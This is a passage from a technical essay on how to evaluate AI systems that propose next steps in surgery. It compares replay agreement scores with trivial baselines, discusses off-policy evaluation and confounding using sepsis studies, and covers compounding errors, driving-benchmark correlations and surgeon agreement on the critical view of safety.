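| Fixed list, by clip counts | 40.9% | 84.9% | not calculated | 60.2% | 92.0% | not calculated |
| Random guesses | 20% | 60% | up to 90% | 20% | 60% | up to 90% |

The fixed list's top-1 score is the share of dissection clips, 298 of 729 in CholecT50 and 299 of 497 in HeiChole. Xu and colleagues scored 679 and 473 frames. That leaves out exactly one clip per operation, 50 and 24 in total, presumably the opening clip, which has no frame before it. Depending on how many of the missing clips were dissection, always answering "dissection" would score between 36.5% and 43.9% on CholecT50 and between 58.1% and 63.2% on HeiChole. The best models may therefore have slightly beaten the fixed list on top-1,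 or fallen several points short. On top-3, the fixed list scores at least 83.8% on CholecT50 and 91.5% on HeiChole, higher than every model.

The models may still have learned something from the pictures. The fixed answer is wrong on every clipping frame, and a model with a lower total may have got some of those right. Clipping accounts for only 140 of the 1,226 video clips, so an ability to predict it would barely raise the total. A tester who cares about bile duct injuries needs agreement for each action separately. For clipping, the tester also needs the share of actual clippings the model predicted and the share of its "clip" proposals that were premature.

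Scores in the relaxed top-3 column are much higher, mostly because of the scoring rule. The model makes three different suggestions from five possible actions, and it misses only if it leaves out both of the surgeon's next two actions. If those two actions differ, random guesses miss only one time in ten. GLM-4v had by far the lowest top-1 score on CholecT50 but scores 96.8% under the relaxed rule. Changing the prompt also moved the scores by about as much as changing the model did. When Xu and colleagues asked for suggestions without first asking for an analysis of the scene, GPT-4o lost 8.7 points on CholecT50 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 5.0.

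The same problem occurs when models only have to recognise what is happening. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How to "train" a surgeon?*, tested 17 general and medical models on seven kinds of operation. The best model recognised the current phase in 24.8% of cases, while always naming the most common phase would have been correct in 29.9%. One model scored 71.2% on the critical view of safety by giving each of the three conditions its most frequent score every time. The model's Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was zero.

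Two others, GPT-4o-mini and Lingshu-32B, often made a more dangerous error, marking conditions as met when the human annotators had given low scores. A task generator with that bias would propose clipping too early. Their accuracies were 15.6% and 9.4%, well below the 32.8% for random answers.

### Adding the history of the operation

Surgeons know what they have already done, but a single frame shows little of it. *Surgical Action Planning with Large Language Models* gave its models the labels of earlier actions, along with either a frame from the latest action or a caption describing it. The test set had 57 samples from 15 CholecT50 operations. The best top-1 score was 47.4% (27 of 57), from a vision-language model fine-tuned on answers that GPT-4o had written. A text-only model without this fine-tuning got 26 right. With so few samples, the best model's true rate could plausibly be anywhere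 from about 35% to 60%, and allowing for correlation between samples from the same patient would widen that range.

Those earlier labels came from the dataset, and no one would enter them by hand during a real operation. *Generalized Recognition of Basic Surgical Actions Enables Skill Assessment* instead gave GPT-4o the labels produced by its own recognition model. On 225 samples from all 50 CholecT50 operations, top-1 agreement averaged 34.0% across operations, and top-3 agreement was 68.0% under the strict rule and 91.6% under the relaxed one. The paper takes the relaxed figure as a sign that the model's reasoning reliably produces valid decisions, but with five possible actions, random guesses would come close to that figure.

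The problem is clearest in the same paper's second test, on stitching the kidney, where only three actions are possible (grasping the needle, pushing it through and pulling the thread). Three different suggestions therefore cover every option, and the relaxed top-3 score was 100%. Top-1 agreement under the strict rule was 37.9% (11 of 29 samples), compared with 33% for picking at random.

Mengya Xu is first author of both papers and of *SAP-Bench*, and all three use the CholecT50 videos, so their results don't independently confirm one another.

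*Predicting future surgical steps during MCA aneurysm clipping using a multimodal transformer* (On, Tangsrivimol and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with a harder task. The model saw 60 seconds of a brain operation and predicted the step for each second of the following 60. The operations treated aneurysms, bulges in an artery that the surgeon closes off with a clip. Two neurosurgeons divided the videos between them and labelled 12 operative steps, plus a dye test of blood flow. The training set had 18 operations and the test set had seven.

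The predictions were right 47.7% of the time with video alone, 60.6% with only the human labels for the past minute, and 68.3% with both. The paper presents 68.3% as an upper bound because a working system would have to recognise the past steps itself and would make mistakes.

Surgical steps last a long time, so predicting that the current step will continue is a better baseline than always naming the most common step, which would be too weak. The surgeon stayed within one step in 54.8% of the 60-second windows, and this rule would be right throughout nearly all of those. In the others, it would be right until the step changed. If the change came on average between a third and half of the way through, the rule would score roughly 70 to 77%, slightly better than the best model. This is only an estimate, because the 54.8% figure may describe all 25 operations, while the accuracy describes seven.

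The model performed worst on the most dangerous steps of the operation. It identified 87% of the frames in which the surgeon was opening the fissure between two lobes of the brain, a long early step. It identified only 33% of the frames in which the surgeon was placing the clip, and 28% of its predictions of that step were correct. Before clipping, the surgeon may temporarily block the artery upstream to limit bleeding. The model identified 12% of the frames showing this step and none of the 32 frames in which the surgeon released the block.

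### Do newer models do better?

Newer models have replaced all seven that Xu and colleagues tested, so those scores can't show how a current model would perform. But the results also show that a poor model can get a high relaxed score, and this will remain true for newer models.

The closest thing to an update is *SurgAtlas* (Bellos, Hardin and colleagues, 2026), which tests models on questions about short surgical clips. It groups next-step prediction with questions about the order of events. On keyhole operations, GPT-5.1 answered 40.8% of this group correctly and GPT-5 answered 38.7%, while a far smaller model that the team had trained on surgical videos reached 46.5%. A language model graded the answers, and the published score combines predictions with questions about the past. Gemini 3.1 Pro appears only in the paper's recognition tests. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also have successors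 now, and there appear to be no published next-step scores for the leading models of autumn 2026.

*SUREON* (Perez, Rau and colleagues, 2026) tested both surgeons and models on 340 questions of ten types, including predicting the next step. No model got more than 53% right overall, and the surgeons got 64.9%. The surgeons' score suggests that even a very good model would fall well short of 100% on such questions, because a short clip often doesn't show enough to determine the answer.

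Perez and colleagues also found that models can answer many surgical questions without seeing the video, by using the usual order of an operation or clues in the wording of the options. They rewrote the wrong options and dropped the training questions that models could answer blind. A model trained on the cleaned data scored 29.1 points higher with the video than without it, up from 8.7 points before the cleaning. A replay tester can run the same check by replacing the frames with black ones. If agreement with the recorded surgeon hardly falls, the model is relying on the textbook order of the operation and would propose the same steps even if the gallbladder were badly inflamed.

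### What the test frame gives away

In SAP-Bench, the model sees the last frame before the surgeon starts the next action. By then the surgeon has already decided what to do, and the frame may reveal that decision. If a clip applier is entering the field, a model can answer "clip" because it recognises the applier, without judging whether the duct is safe to clip. The applier is easy to recognise. *Generalized Recognition of Basic Surgical Actions Enables Skill Assessment* reports that its recogniser did especially well on clipping, and attributes this to the distinctive instruments.

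This leaked intent would be missing in real use, because a surgeon who wants advice on whether to clip needs it before picking up the applier, when the frame doesn't show one. Nobody seems to have measured how much the leak inflates the scores. The SAP-Bench models probably gained little from it, given how low they scored, but a stronger model could gain more and look safer than it is. A tester can measure the effect by moving the frame back by five, ten and thirty seconds, or by blanking out the instruments, and recording how far agreement on clipping falls. Predicting a whole minute ahead, as On and colleagues did, reduces the problem, although the leak can still affect the first few seconds of each minute.

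SAP-Bench also doesn't test timing. It queries the model only on frames where the surgeon is about to begin a new action, so the model never has to decide whether the current task should continue. A generator that makes a decision every three seconds, as SRT-H does, would make about 60 decisions during an average CholecT50 dissection, and at all but one of them the surgeon kept dissecting. If the model proposed clipping at any of those moments, the premature clip could injure the patient, but the benchmark doesn't test them. Running the model every few seconds throughout the recording takes more computing time but needs no new labels.

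### When the recorded surgeon is the wrong standard

Scoring proposals by their agreement with the recorded surgeon treats whatever that surgeon did as correct. In one case in *Generalized Recognition of Basic Surgical Actions Enables Skill Assessment*, the recorded surgeon began clipping, while GPT-4o proposed more dissection. The surgeons who reviewed the case also proposed more dissection, because they interpreted the critical view of safety more strictly. Comparison with the recording counted GPT-4o's more cautious proposal as an error, though it would have given a match to a model that had learned to copy hasty surgeons.

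Li, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Trajectory Similarity*, tested how well common scoring methods separate acceptable from unacceptable plans for gastric bypass, an operation that reroutes the gut for weight loss. Two surgeons wrote down which steps each phase requires and which orderings of steps it forbids. The team then assembled 191 sequences that obey all the rules and 199 that break at least one, and scored each against the standard sequence for its phase.

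Edit distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into another, accepted only 18.8% of the valid sequences because it penalised harmless variation. A measure of whether steps come in the same relative order accepted 93.2% of the valid sequences but rejected only 17.1% of the invalid ones.

Li and colleagues used language models as judges, but this did not solve the problem. Gemini 3 Pro accepted nearly all the valid sequences but caught only 11.3% of those whose sole fault was the order of steps. Claude 4.5 Sonnet caught 80.3% of these but rejected 38% of the valid sequences. A language model approved one sequence that put dye into the gut before clamping it, on the grounds that all the required steps were present. The dye would have run past the join that the surgeon was checking for leaks, making the check worthless.

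Wherever surgeons can agree on written rules, those rules are therefore a better standard than resemblance to what the recorded surgeon did. For gallbladder removal, the obvious rules are that the surgeon achieves the critical view of safety before placing clips and places the clips before cutting. A program can check the second rule from a list of proposals if cutting the duct has its own label, but somebody has to look at the anatomy in the frame to check the first.

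### Whose operations are on the recordings

The recordings in these studies come mostly from operations that went to plan. On and colleagues started with 42 videos by a single neurosurgeon and kept 25 uncomplicated ones, leaving out giant, recurrent and multiple aneurysms. In the gallbladder test of *Generalized Recognition of Basic Surgical Actions Enables Skill Assessment*, every segment ends with the surgeon dividing the cystic duct, so the test excludes patients whose surgeon looked at the anatomy and switched to a bailout procedure before that point. Bellos and colleagues collected their videos from YouTube and Perez and colleagues used narrated teaching videos, and surgeons have little reason to publish operations that went badly.

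The recordings probably include no injuries. At a rate of 0.4% for all bile duct injuries in planned operations, a random sample of 74 has about a 74% chance of containing none. If the sample does contain one, the recording shows the surgeon making the mistake, and a model that proposes the same action is scored as correct.

Agreement may also fall when the model moves to another hospital, where the cameras, instruments and habits differ, as Pescio and colleagues warn in their review. Few measurements compare hospitals on the same operation, and the clearest comes from phase recognition. *CPKD* (2025) reports that its model, which follows the endoscopic removal of early tumours from the gut lining, had an accuracy of 88.9% on its own test videos and 87.9% on 95 videos from two other centres.

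The Jaccard index fell more, from 82.6% to 77.1%. For a given phase, this index divides the number of frames where the prediction and the truth both show that phase by the number where either does. If the index is averaged over phases, as is usual, the drop suggests more mistakes in short phases, which hardly affect overall accuracy. Scores also varied widely between videos, with a standard deviation of about 16 points on the Jaccard index in both groups.

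The recogniser's accuracy fell much more in *Generalized Recognition of Basic Surgical Actions Enables Skill Assessment*, from about 91% on gallbladder clips to 62.1% on kidney clips from a Hong Kong hospital. Both the hospital and the type of operation changed, so the drop can't be attributed to either alone. The gallbladder figure may also be inflated, since CholecT50 is part of the collection the team used to build the recogniser.

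A planner that depends on such a recogniser needs several labels to be right at once, so its input contains an error more often than any single label is wrong. If errors are independent, GPT-4o receives a fully correct history of five clips 62% of the time on the gallbladder videos and 9% on the kidney videos.

### Faults that replay can find

A developer can still learn a good deal from replay before connecting a generator to a robot or showing its output to a surgeon. Replay shows whether the model proposes only tasks that the executor can carry out, and whether it proposes them in a possible order. When the model runs through whole recordings, the tester can also measure how far ahead of the surgeon's first clip the model starts proposing one, and send the early proposals to someone who can judge the anatomy. Playing the video at normal speed shows whether the model answers fast enough,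 since a robot that needs a new task every three seconds can't use a model that takes ten seconds to answer.

Low agreement alone is a poor reason to reject a generator. Better reasons are that it does not beat a fixed answer on the actions that matter, or that it breaks a rule surgeons accept. A small number of recordings can reveal these failures. If a generator proposes cutting an unclipped duct in one operation in ten, 50 recordings have a 99.5% chance of exposing the fault. Finding no such fault in 50 recordings is much weaker evidence in the generator's favour, because the fault could still occur in up to about 6% of similar operations.

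## Estimating what would have happened if the proposal had been followed

When a generator's proposal differs from what the surgeon did, the recording shows only the result of the surgeon's choice. The same patient's outcome under the proposal is unobserved, and statisticians call it the counterfactual.

Neither agreement nor disagreement with the surgeon proves whether the generator was right. A proposal can match what the surgeon did in a successful operation and still be unsafe, because risky actions usually turn out well. Suppose that clipping before the anatomy is clear injures one patient in 50 (an invented figure). Then 49 of every 50 recordings of this habit end without an injury, and a generator that has learned the habit matches the surgeon in all 50.

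### Imitation against reinforcement learning

The missing outcomes make even a large difference in scores hard to interpret. Boels and colleagues compared two ways of training a model to predict the actions in CholecT50. In imitation learning, the model learns to copy the recorded surgeon. In reinforcement learning, it tries actions and learns to favour those that earn a higher numerical reward. Their imitation model, DARIL, had a mean average precision of 33.6% when predicting one second ahead and 29.2% at ten seconds. A reinforcement learner that practised inside a world model scored 14.0% and 3.1% at the same intervals, and another that learned directly from the videos scored 22.6% and 15.9%.

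Boels and colleagues attribute the gap to the test, which scores a model by how closely it resembles an expert. A model that learned a different but equally good way to operate would therefore score badly. This could happen with any reinforcement learner, and replay would not reveal it.

A simpler explanation is that these particular models were weak, and the details of the experiment support this. The reward measured how closely the predicted actions matched the surgeon's, so the models were trained to imitate the surgeon rather than to find a better way to operate. Their score of 3.1% is close to what random guessing would achieve. A frame contains at most three of the 100 possible actions, so the average action appears in no more than 3% of frames, and a random ranking scores roughly that share. A competent surgeon with different habits would surely match the recording more often than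 chance. Boels and colleagues list sparse rewards, missing outcome data and probable overfitting among the limitations.

Both explanations may be partly true. The scores can't distinguish between them, but surgeons could by reviewing the mismatched proposals without knowing which model made each one.

### Reweighting the operations that happen to match

Off-policy evaluation tries to estimate the missing outcomes. It looks for recorded operations in which the surgeon happened to do what the generator would have proposed, and gives their outcomes extra weight. The basic method is importance sampling, which Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, explain for treatment models that learn from hospital records. With *N* recorded patients, the estimate is

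V = (1/*N*) × Σ *w*ₙ*R*ₙ

where *R*ₙ is the outcome for patient *n*, for example 1 for an injury and 0 for none. The weight *w*ₙ is a product over all the decisions *t* in that patient's operation:

*w*ₙ = ∏ₜ G(*a*ₜ | *x*ₜ) / S(*a*ₜ | *x*ₜ)

Here *x*ₜ is the situation, *a*ₜ is what the surgeon did, G is the probability that the generator would propose that action in that situation, and S is the probability that surgeons would take it.

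For example, an operation might have only one decision. In 1,000 recordings that reach the same situation, surgeons bail out in 200 and carry on in 800. The generator always proposes bailing out, so G is 1 for a bailout and 0 for carrying on. Each of the 200 bailouts gets a weight of 1/0.2 = 5, and the other 800 operations get a weight of zero. If one of the 200 patients suffered an injury, the estimated injury rate is 5/1,000, or 0.5%.

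Importance sampling needs overlap, meaning that surgeons must sometimes have done what the generator proposes in the same situation. If the generator proposes a clip where no recorded surgeon placed one, the recordings cannot show what would have happened. Importance sampling is therefore least useful for the strangest proposals, which testers most need to check.

Even with overlap, the number of usable recordings falls quickly as the number of decisions grows, because the weights for each decision are multiplied together. If the generator makes one definite proposal at each decision, a single mismatch reduces the weight of the whole operation to zero. Suppose an operation has 17 decisions and the surgeon agrees with the generator on each with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others. All 17 match in about 17% of operations (0.9¹⁷), so a collection of 1,000 operations yields about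 167 usable ones.

A sample of 167 operations is too small to measure rare injuries. At the 0.23% rate of the Medicare laparoscopic patients, it has a 32% chance of containing any injury. If it contains none, the upper limit on the generator's injury rate is about 1.8%, eight times the surgeons' rate. Collecting 1,300 usable operations would take about 7,800 recordings. With 80% agreement at each decision, 1,000 recordings would yield only 23 usable operations.

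Real disagreements aren't independent. They probably cluster in difficult operations, so more than 167 recordings would match from beginning to end, but most of these would be easy cases.

A tester can keep more of the data by asking a narrower question, such as what would happen if the generator decided only whether to bail out and the surgeon decided everything else. A recording then has to match the generator's choice at one decision instead of 17. The answer no longer covers the generator's other proposals, but a large surgical registry might contain enough cases to answer the question for bailouts.

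### What the surgeon knew and the camera didn't record

Importance sampling also assumes that the recorded situation includes everything that influenced both the surgeon's choice and the patient's outcome. Surgical video leaves out many of these influences. The surgeon may feel that the gallbladder is stuck when the grasper pulls on it, may know that the patient has had several attacks of inflammation, or may have just heard the anaesthetist say that the blood pressure is falling.

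An invented example shows how large the error can be. The video looks the same in 1,000 operations, but the tissue feels stuck in 200 of them.

| How the tissue feels | Operations | Surgeon carries on | Injury rate after carrying on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | 800 | 760 | 0.1% |
| Stuck | 200 | 40 | 5% |

The tester has 800 recordings in which the surgeon carried on, with 2.76 injuries on average, a rate of 0.35%. The tester uses this rate as the estimate for a generator that always proposes carrying on. The generator's true injury rate would be 1.08%, about three times as high, because it would also propose carrying on in the 160 stuck cases where the surgeons felt the danger and stopped. More recordings would make the tester more confident in the estimate without correcting the error.

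Recording the forces on the instruments and the talk in the room would let the analysis account for them. For factors that remain unrecorded, *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a sensitivity analysis. The analyst sets a bound on how strongly these factors could influence the choice and the outcome, then calculates the range of results compatible with that bound. If the range is wide, unrecorded factors could explain the apparent benefit.

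### The AI Clinician and its critics

Researchers have already argued over these problems in the treatment of sepsis, in which an infection leads to organ failure. The AI Clinician, a reinforcement learning model from 2018, recommends doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). According to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, the developers trained it on 17,083 intensive care patients and divided each stay into four-hour blocks. In each block, the model assigns the patient to one of 750 states and suggests a dose of each treatment.

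Gottesman and colleagues, a group that included three of the AI Clinician's developers, tested a similar model and found very little usable data. Of 3,855 patients in the test set, an average of only 25 had received exactly the treatment that the model recommended throughout. Their stays averaged 3.7 blocks, compared with 13 for all patients, so they were also unusual. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action matched only 167 patients. (The same number in the surgical example above is a coincidence.)

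One of the estimators tested ranked a policy of never treating anyone above all others, including the doctors'. The only patients whose care matched this policy had received neither fluid nor vasopressors, and they were less ill to begin with. A surgical generator that never proposed a bailout could benefit in the same way, because the matching recordings would be operations in which the surgeon never needed one, and those would have a low injury rate.

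The group also noticed that models tended to recommend very little treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors treat nearly all of these patients aggressively, and many die anyway. The models had almost no data on leaving them untreated, so they rated this rarely tried option as possibly better. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) describes a similar criticism from 2019, that common treatments for the severely ill have reliably poor results, while estimates of how well rare treatments work can be high but noisy.

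Jeter and colleagues criticised the AI Clinician in 2019, reporting that a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors' treatment in most of their estimates. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that this comparison was unfair, because the weights exclude every patient who received a drug and leave only the healthiest. They argued that their own model could not be benefiting from the same bias, since it recommends more vasopressor on average than doctors give. They also pointed out that Jeter and colleagues had built a different model on far fewer patients.

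The reply addresses the specific criticism but also confirms a weakness of the method, since a policy's score depends on which patients happened to receive treatment that matched it. Komorowski and colleagues wrote that little can be inferred where the model and the doctors differ, whichever of them was right. They had tried to limit the problem by allowing the model to suggest only treatments that doctors gave fairly often. Even so, in nearly a third of the states (237 of 750), no more than 5% of patients had received the suggested treatment. They agreed with their critics that the model needed prospective testing before doctors used it.

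Newer studies have similar problems. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (2025), Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues trained a model to decide when to start vasopressin, a second drug for raising blood pressure, and tested it on patients from 227 other hospitals. The model scored higher than the doctors under weighted importance sampling. A separate analysis found 19% lower odds of death when the doctors' decisions matched the model's. But the model would have given vasopressin to 87% of patients, while doctors gave it to 31%. Even among the 2,362 patients for whom both chose the drug, they chose the same hour for only 338 (14%).

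The link between following the rule and survival was no longer statistically significant when Kalimouttou and colleagues used two-hour blocks or weighted every part of the reward equally. They also calculated that an unmeasured factor could explain the whole result if it raised both the chance of following the rule and the chance of death by about 46%. Such a factor is plausible in sepsis. They call for randomized trials before anyone uses the rule at the bedside.

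### Predicting outcomes instead of reweighting them

An analyst can also train a model on the records to predict how a patient would fare under the new policy, instead of weighting patients. A common method, fitted Q-evaluation, predicts the total future reward from the present situation and action, assuming that the policy makes every later decision. It uses data from all the patients and produces an estimate even where no doctor did what the policy proposes, but that estimate is an extrapolation and may be far too favorable. When Gottesman and colleagues estimated their policy's value with a learned model of the patients, the result implied that no patients would die, in a population where 21% died.

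The choice of outcome can also mislead. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) examined the choice of clot-preventing drugs for 44,894 stroke patients in South Korea. Importance sampling left an effective sample of 0.21% of the full one, so Rhee used fitted Q-evaluation. This method estimated a small advantage for the model over the doctors (*p* = 0.0002), which only a very strong hidden factor could have explained. But the reward depended heavily on disability after three months, which largely reflects the stroke's severity on arrival. When Rhee removed the part of the outcome predicted by the patient's initial condition, three quarters of the advantage disappeared, and the rest was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.29).

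Surgical outcomes have the same weakness, because blood loss and operating time depend heavily on how inflamed the gallbladder was at the start. A model might score well on them only because its proposals matched what surgeons did in the easier cases. Rhee's result also shows that passing a check for hidden factors isn't enough, because the problem was a recorded factor built into the reward.

Using several methods catches some errors. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) compares a regression estimate with a "doubly robust" one, which combines regression and weights. Regression fails when it extrapolates and weighting fails when the weights are unstable, so the paper treats agreement between the two estimates as more informative than either alone. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in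 Healthcare*, warns that agreement doesn't remove the assumptions the methods share. If the data don't include how the tissue felt, both methods can give the same wrong answer. *EHR-MPC* (2026) adds tests on simulated patients, which avoid unstable weights but depend on the accuracy of the simulation.

An analyst can also check whether reweighting has made the patients comparable in age, blood pressure and other recorded characteristics. *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* (2026) did this for sepsis and found that balance was achievable only for the first two time steps. Balance improved when there were fewer possible actions, and shorter sequences might also help. This is another reason to evaluate a single surgical decision, such as whether to bail out, rather than a whole operation.

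Researchers also have much less data for surgery. The sepsis studies had records of thousands of patients, including which of them died. CholecT50 covers 50 operations, and Boels and colleagues had no patient outcomes. For now, off-policy evaluation can't provide a credible injury rate for a surgical task generator.

The AI Clinician's developers have since turned to other kinds of testing. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, defined four clinical hazards in sepsis treatment as part of a safety assessment of the model. Imperial College London's *Passive evaluation in operational environment of the AI Clinician decision support system* is a protocol for observing the software in four working intensive care units.

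### Small mistakes that lead to unrecorded situations

All these estimates concern situations that doctors or surgeons reached, but a generator that controls a robot will also reach others. Suppose it proposes clipping the duct before the duct is free, and the robot closes the clip over a fold of fat as well. The duct is now half closed under a crooked clip. This situation may never appear in the recordings, because the surgeons cleared the fat first. The model would then have no example of what to do, so its next proposal would be more likely to be wrong, and the operation would move further from anything in the data.

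In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved a limit on how much worse the model can perform than the expert. Let ε be the chance that the model makes a mistake in a situation taken from the expert's recordings, and let *T* be the number of decisions. If each decision adds a loss of at most 1, the model's expected total loss exceeds the expert's by at most ε*T*².

A simplified version of the argument shows where the square comes from. The chance of a first mistake at decision *t* is at most ε. In the worst case, every decision from then on is wrong, which makes *T* − *t* + 1 mistakes. Multiplying this by ε and adding up over all the decisions gives ε*T*(*T* + 1)/2, which is never more than ε*T*². With ε = 0.01 and *T* = 17, the replay estimate would be 0.17 mistakes per operation, the worst-case sum is 1.53 and the bound is 2.89. Doubling the length of the operation doubles the replay estimate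 but quadruples the bound.

The bound describes a model that never recovers from a mistake, and many models will do better. A missed grasp can be retried in a few seconds, but a cut through the common bile duct is permanent. Two generators with the same replay score can therefore pose very different risks, depending on where they make mistakes and whether they can recover.

Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy in 2011 called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The developer runs the model and asks an expert what it should do in each situation its actions lead to. The developer then adds the answers to the training data, retrains the model and repeats the process. If the expert can easily recover from the model's mistakes, the extra error grows in proportion to *T* instead of *T*².

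*Yell At Your Robot* (Shi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to a high-level policy that gives a robot verbal instructions, much as a surgical task generator does. The two-armed robot did household tasks such as packing three items into a bag. When it went wrong, a person gave a correction such as "move the left arm towards me", which temporarily replaced the policy's instruction. The team then retrained the high-level policy on these corrections and left the low-level one unchanged. The robot's success rate without live corrections rose from 15% to 45%, close to the 50% it achieved with them. The SRT-H team also used DAgger, and compared their robot with a version trained without it.

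Shi and colleagues tried to avoid training the robot on its operators' mistakes. During the original demonstrations, operators pressed one foot pedal for a new instruction and another for a correction, so the team could remove the footage leading up to each correction. Surgical recordings also contain slips followed by recoveries, and an imitation model trained on all of the footage may learn the slips as well as the recoveries.

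DAgger requires the model to make mistakes, so a surgical team cannot collect the data on patients and would have to use simulators, plastic models or animal tissue. Corrections from those settings may not cover what happens in an inflamed and bleeding patient. Surgeons can also use the same sessions to measure the errors that replay misses, by recording how often they overrule the generator in situations that result from following its earlier proposals.

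### Replay scores and closed-loop driving

Researchers on self-driving cars can check how far to trust replay, because many driving models have both a replay score and a closed-loop score. The early results were discouraging. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Dauner and colleagues found no meaningful correlation between the two scores in 2023 when replay measured distance from the human driver's path. In a competition that year, the method with the best replay score drove poorly in closed loop. In 2024, Li and colleagues matched the best replay scores on a popular dataset with a simple network that used only the car's own motion, such as its speed and acceleration. The network had no information about the road or other cars, just as the fixed list of actions in SAP-Bench did not depend on the picture.

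Later replay tests score safety and progress instead of resemblance. Wang and colleagues collected published results for eight models tested on both NAVSIM, a replay test of this kind, and Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test in a simulator. They used seven models for the older distance measure. They calculated rank correlations, which equal 1 when two tests rank the models in the same order.

| Replay measure | Rank correlation with closed-loop score |
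|---|---|
| Distance from the human driver's path (lower is better) | −0.36 |
| Avoiding collisions | 0.45 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.71 |
| Making progress along the route | 0.83 |
| Combined safety and progress score | 0.90 |

The correlation of −0.36 may be unreliable, because the seven pairs of scores that Wang and colleagues print give about −0.14, which is even weaker. The correlation of 0.90 is high but comes from only eight models, so the true value could plausibly be as low as 0.5.

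The weak result for collisions is partly explained by the scores being compared. The models' collision scores in replay ranged only from 97.8 to 99.5, which leaves little to correlate, and the closed-loop score combines safety with reaching the destination. The SafeDrive model had the best replay scores for avoiding collisions and staying on the road but came fifth in closed loop, which Wang and colleagues attribute to penalties for driving too slowly. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether replay can predict crashes. A surgical closed-loop test that reported only how many operations were completed would have the same flaw, because it would penalise a generator that stopped for good reason.

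Wang and colleagues suggest that a "snowball effect" explains the remaining gap. A car that drives slightly too slowly loses almost nothing in a four-second replay, but over a whole route it may miss a green light, wait through the red one, fall behind and run out of time. Their data fit this explanation but can't prove it.

Recorded tissue doesn't react to a generator's proposals, just as other cars in a driving replay follow their recorded paths whatever the model does. *iPad* (2025), which describes a driving model, tested 20 saved versions of each of two designs. Versions that scored better on avoiding collisions in replay tended to drive worse in closed loop. The paper attributes this partly to the other cars not reacting in replay.

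A replay score may be more useful to a developer comparing versions of one model than to a hospital comparing products. According to Wang and colleagues, a Waymo team found in 2025 that closed-loop failures fell predictably as replay error fell within one family of models, but that this relationship did not hold between families. The *iPad* result limits even the developer's use of the score, since its versions also shared a design. However, the Waymo team tracked overall prediction error as models and data grew, while *iPad* compared separate safety scores between versions from the same training.

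*DriveHierarchy* (2026) tested vision-language models, the kind most often used as surgical planners, and compared their scores on recorded scenes with their performance in closed-loop driving. The correlation with driving performance was 0.66 for locating things in the scene, 0.60 for combining them into an understanding of the situation, and 0.42 for higher-level reasoning. Choosing the next surgical task seems closest to higher-level reasoning, for which recorded scores predicted driving performance least well.

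*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that closed-loop scores also depend on the controller, the simulator and chance, and recommends using at least one open-loop test and one closed-loop test. Surgical researchers seem not to have published a collection of generators scored both ways. A team could start one by saving a dozen versions of its own generator, replaying the same recordings through each, and then letting each direct the same robot on animal tissue. If the versions that made the fewest dangerous proposals in replay also made the fewest on tissue, the team would have grounds for using replay to choose between later versions of that generator.

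## Asking surgeons to judge the proposals

In expert review, the tester shows a surgeon the moment before a decision and the generator's proposal, and the surgeon marks the proposal as acceptable, pointless or dangerous. This corrects some flaws in the replay test. If the generator proposes clearing the back of Calot's triangle and the recorded surgeon began at the front, the reviewer can accept the difference instead of counting an error. If the recorded surgeon clipped too early and the generator proposes the same, the reviewer can mark the proposal as dangerous even though it matches the recording.

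### Two surgeons' preferences in SAP-Bench

Xu and colleagues tried a limited version of this on the CholecT50 half of their benchmark. Two board-certified surgeons, A and B, viewed samples from the 50 operations and named the next action they would prefer. GPT-4o's first suggestion matched surgeon B in 38.3% of samples and at least one of the two surgeons in 58.5%. The paper reports 64 samples, but no whole number of matches out of 64 produces either percentage. Both percentages would fit 94 samples, with 36 and 55 matches.

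Accepting either surgeon's answer can raise a model's score but not lower it, because matches with B still count and any matches with A are added. With five possible actions, a random guess matches a given surgeon 20% of the time, but it matches one of the two 40% of the time when they chose different actions.

The paper doesn't report how often the surgeons agreed with each other, but its percentages can be used to work out a minimum for how often they disagreed. If there were 94 samples, GPT-4o matched surgeon A but not surgeon B in 19 of them. Xu and colleagues write that it did best against surgeon B, so it must have matched B but not A in at least another 19. The surgeons therefore chose different actions in at least 38 of the 94 samples, or 40%.

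A model's score against "either surgeon" means little without a human score to compare it with. The tester could score surgeon A against B and the recorded surgeon, accepting either answer, and then score the model against the same pair. But an action can be acceptable even if neither surgeon preferred it. Suction, for example, might do no harm at a moment when both would have chosen something else. It makes more sense to have surgeons judge the model's proposals directly. One surgeon's approval may be enough to excuse a harmless variation, but it shouldn't cancel another surgeon's warning.

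### How far surgeons agree on safety

The best data on this come from Endoscapes, a collection of 201 recorded gallbladder removals. *The Endoscapes Dataset for Surgical Scene Segmentation* (Murali, Alapatt and colleagues, 2023) describes how three clinical experts independently rated 11,090 frames for the three conditions of the critical view of safety. The frames are five seconds apart and run from the moment a rater can first judge any of the conditions to the first clip on the cystic duct or artery, which is when a premature clip would do damage. The majority vote becomes the official label.

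Murali and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of frames on which two raters agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each answers yes. Kappa, averaged over the three pairs of raters, was 0.33 for two structures entering the gallbladder, 0.53 for the clearing of Calot's triangle, 0.44 for the cystic plate and 0.38 for all three conditions together.

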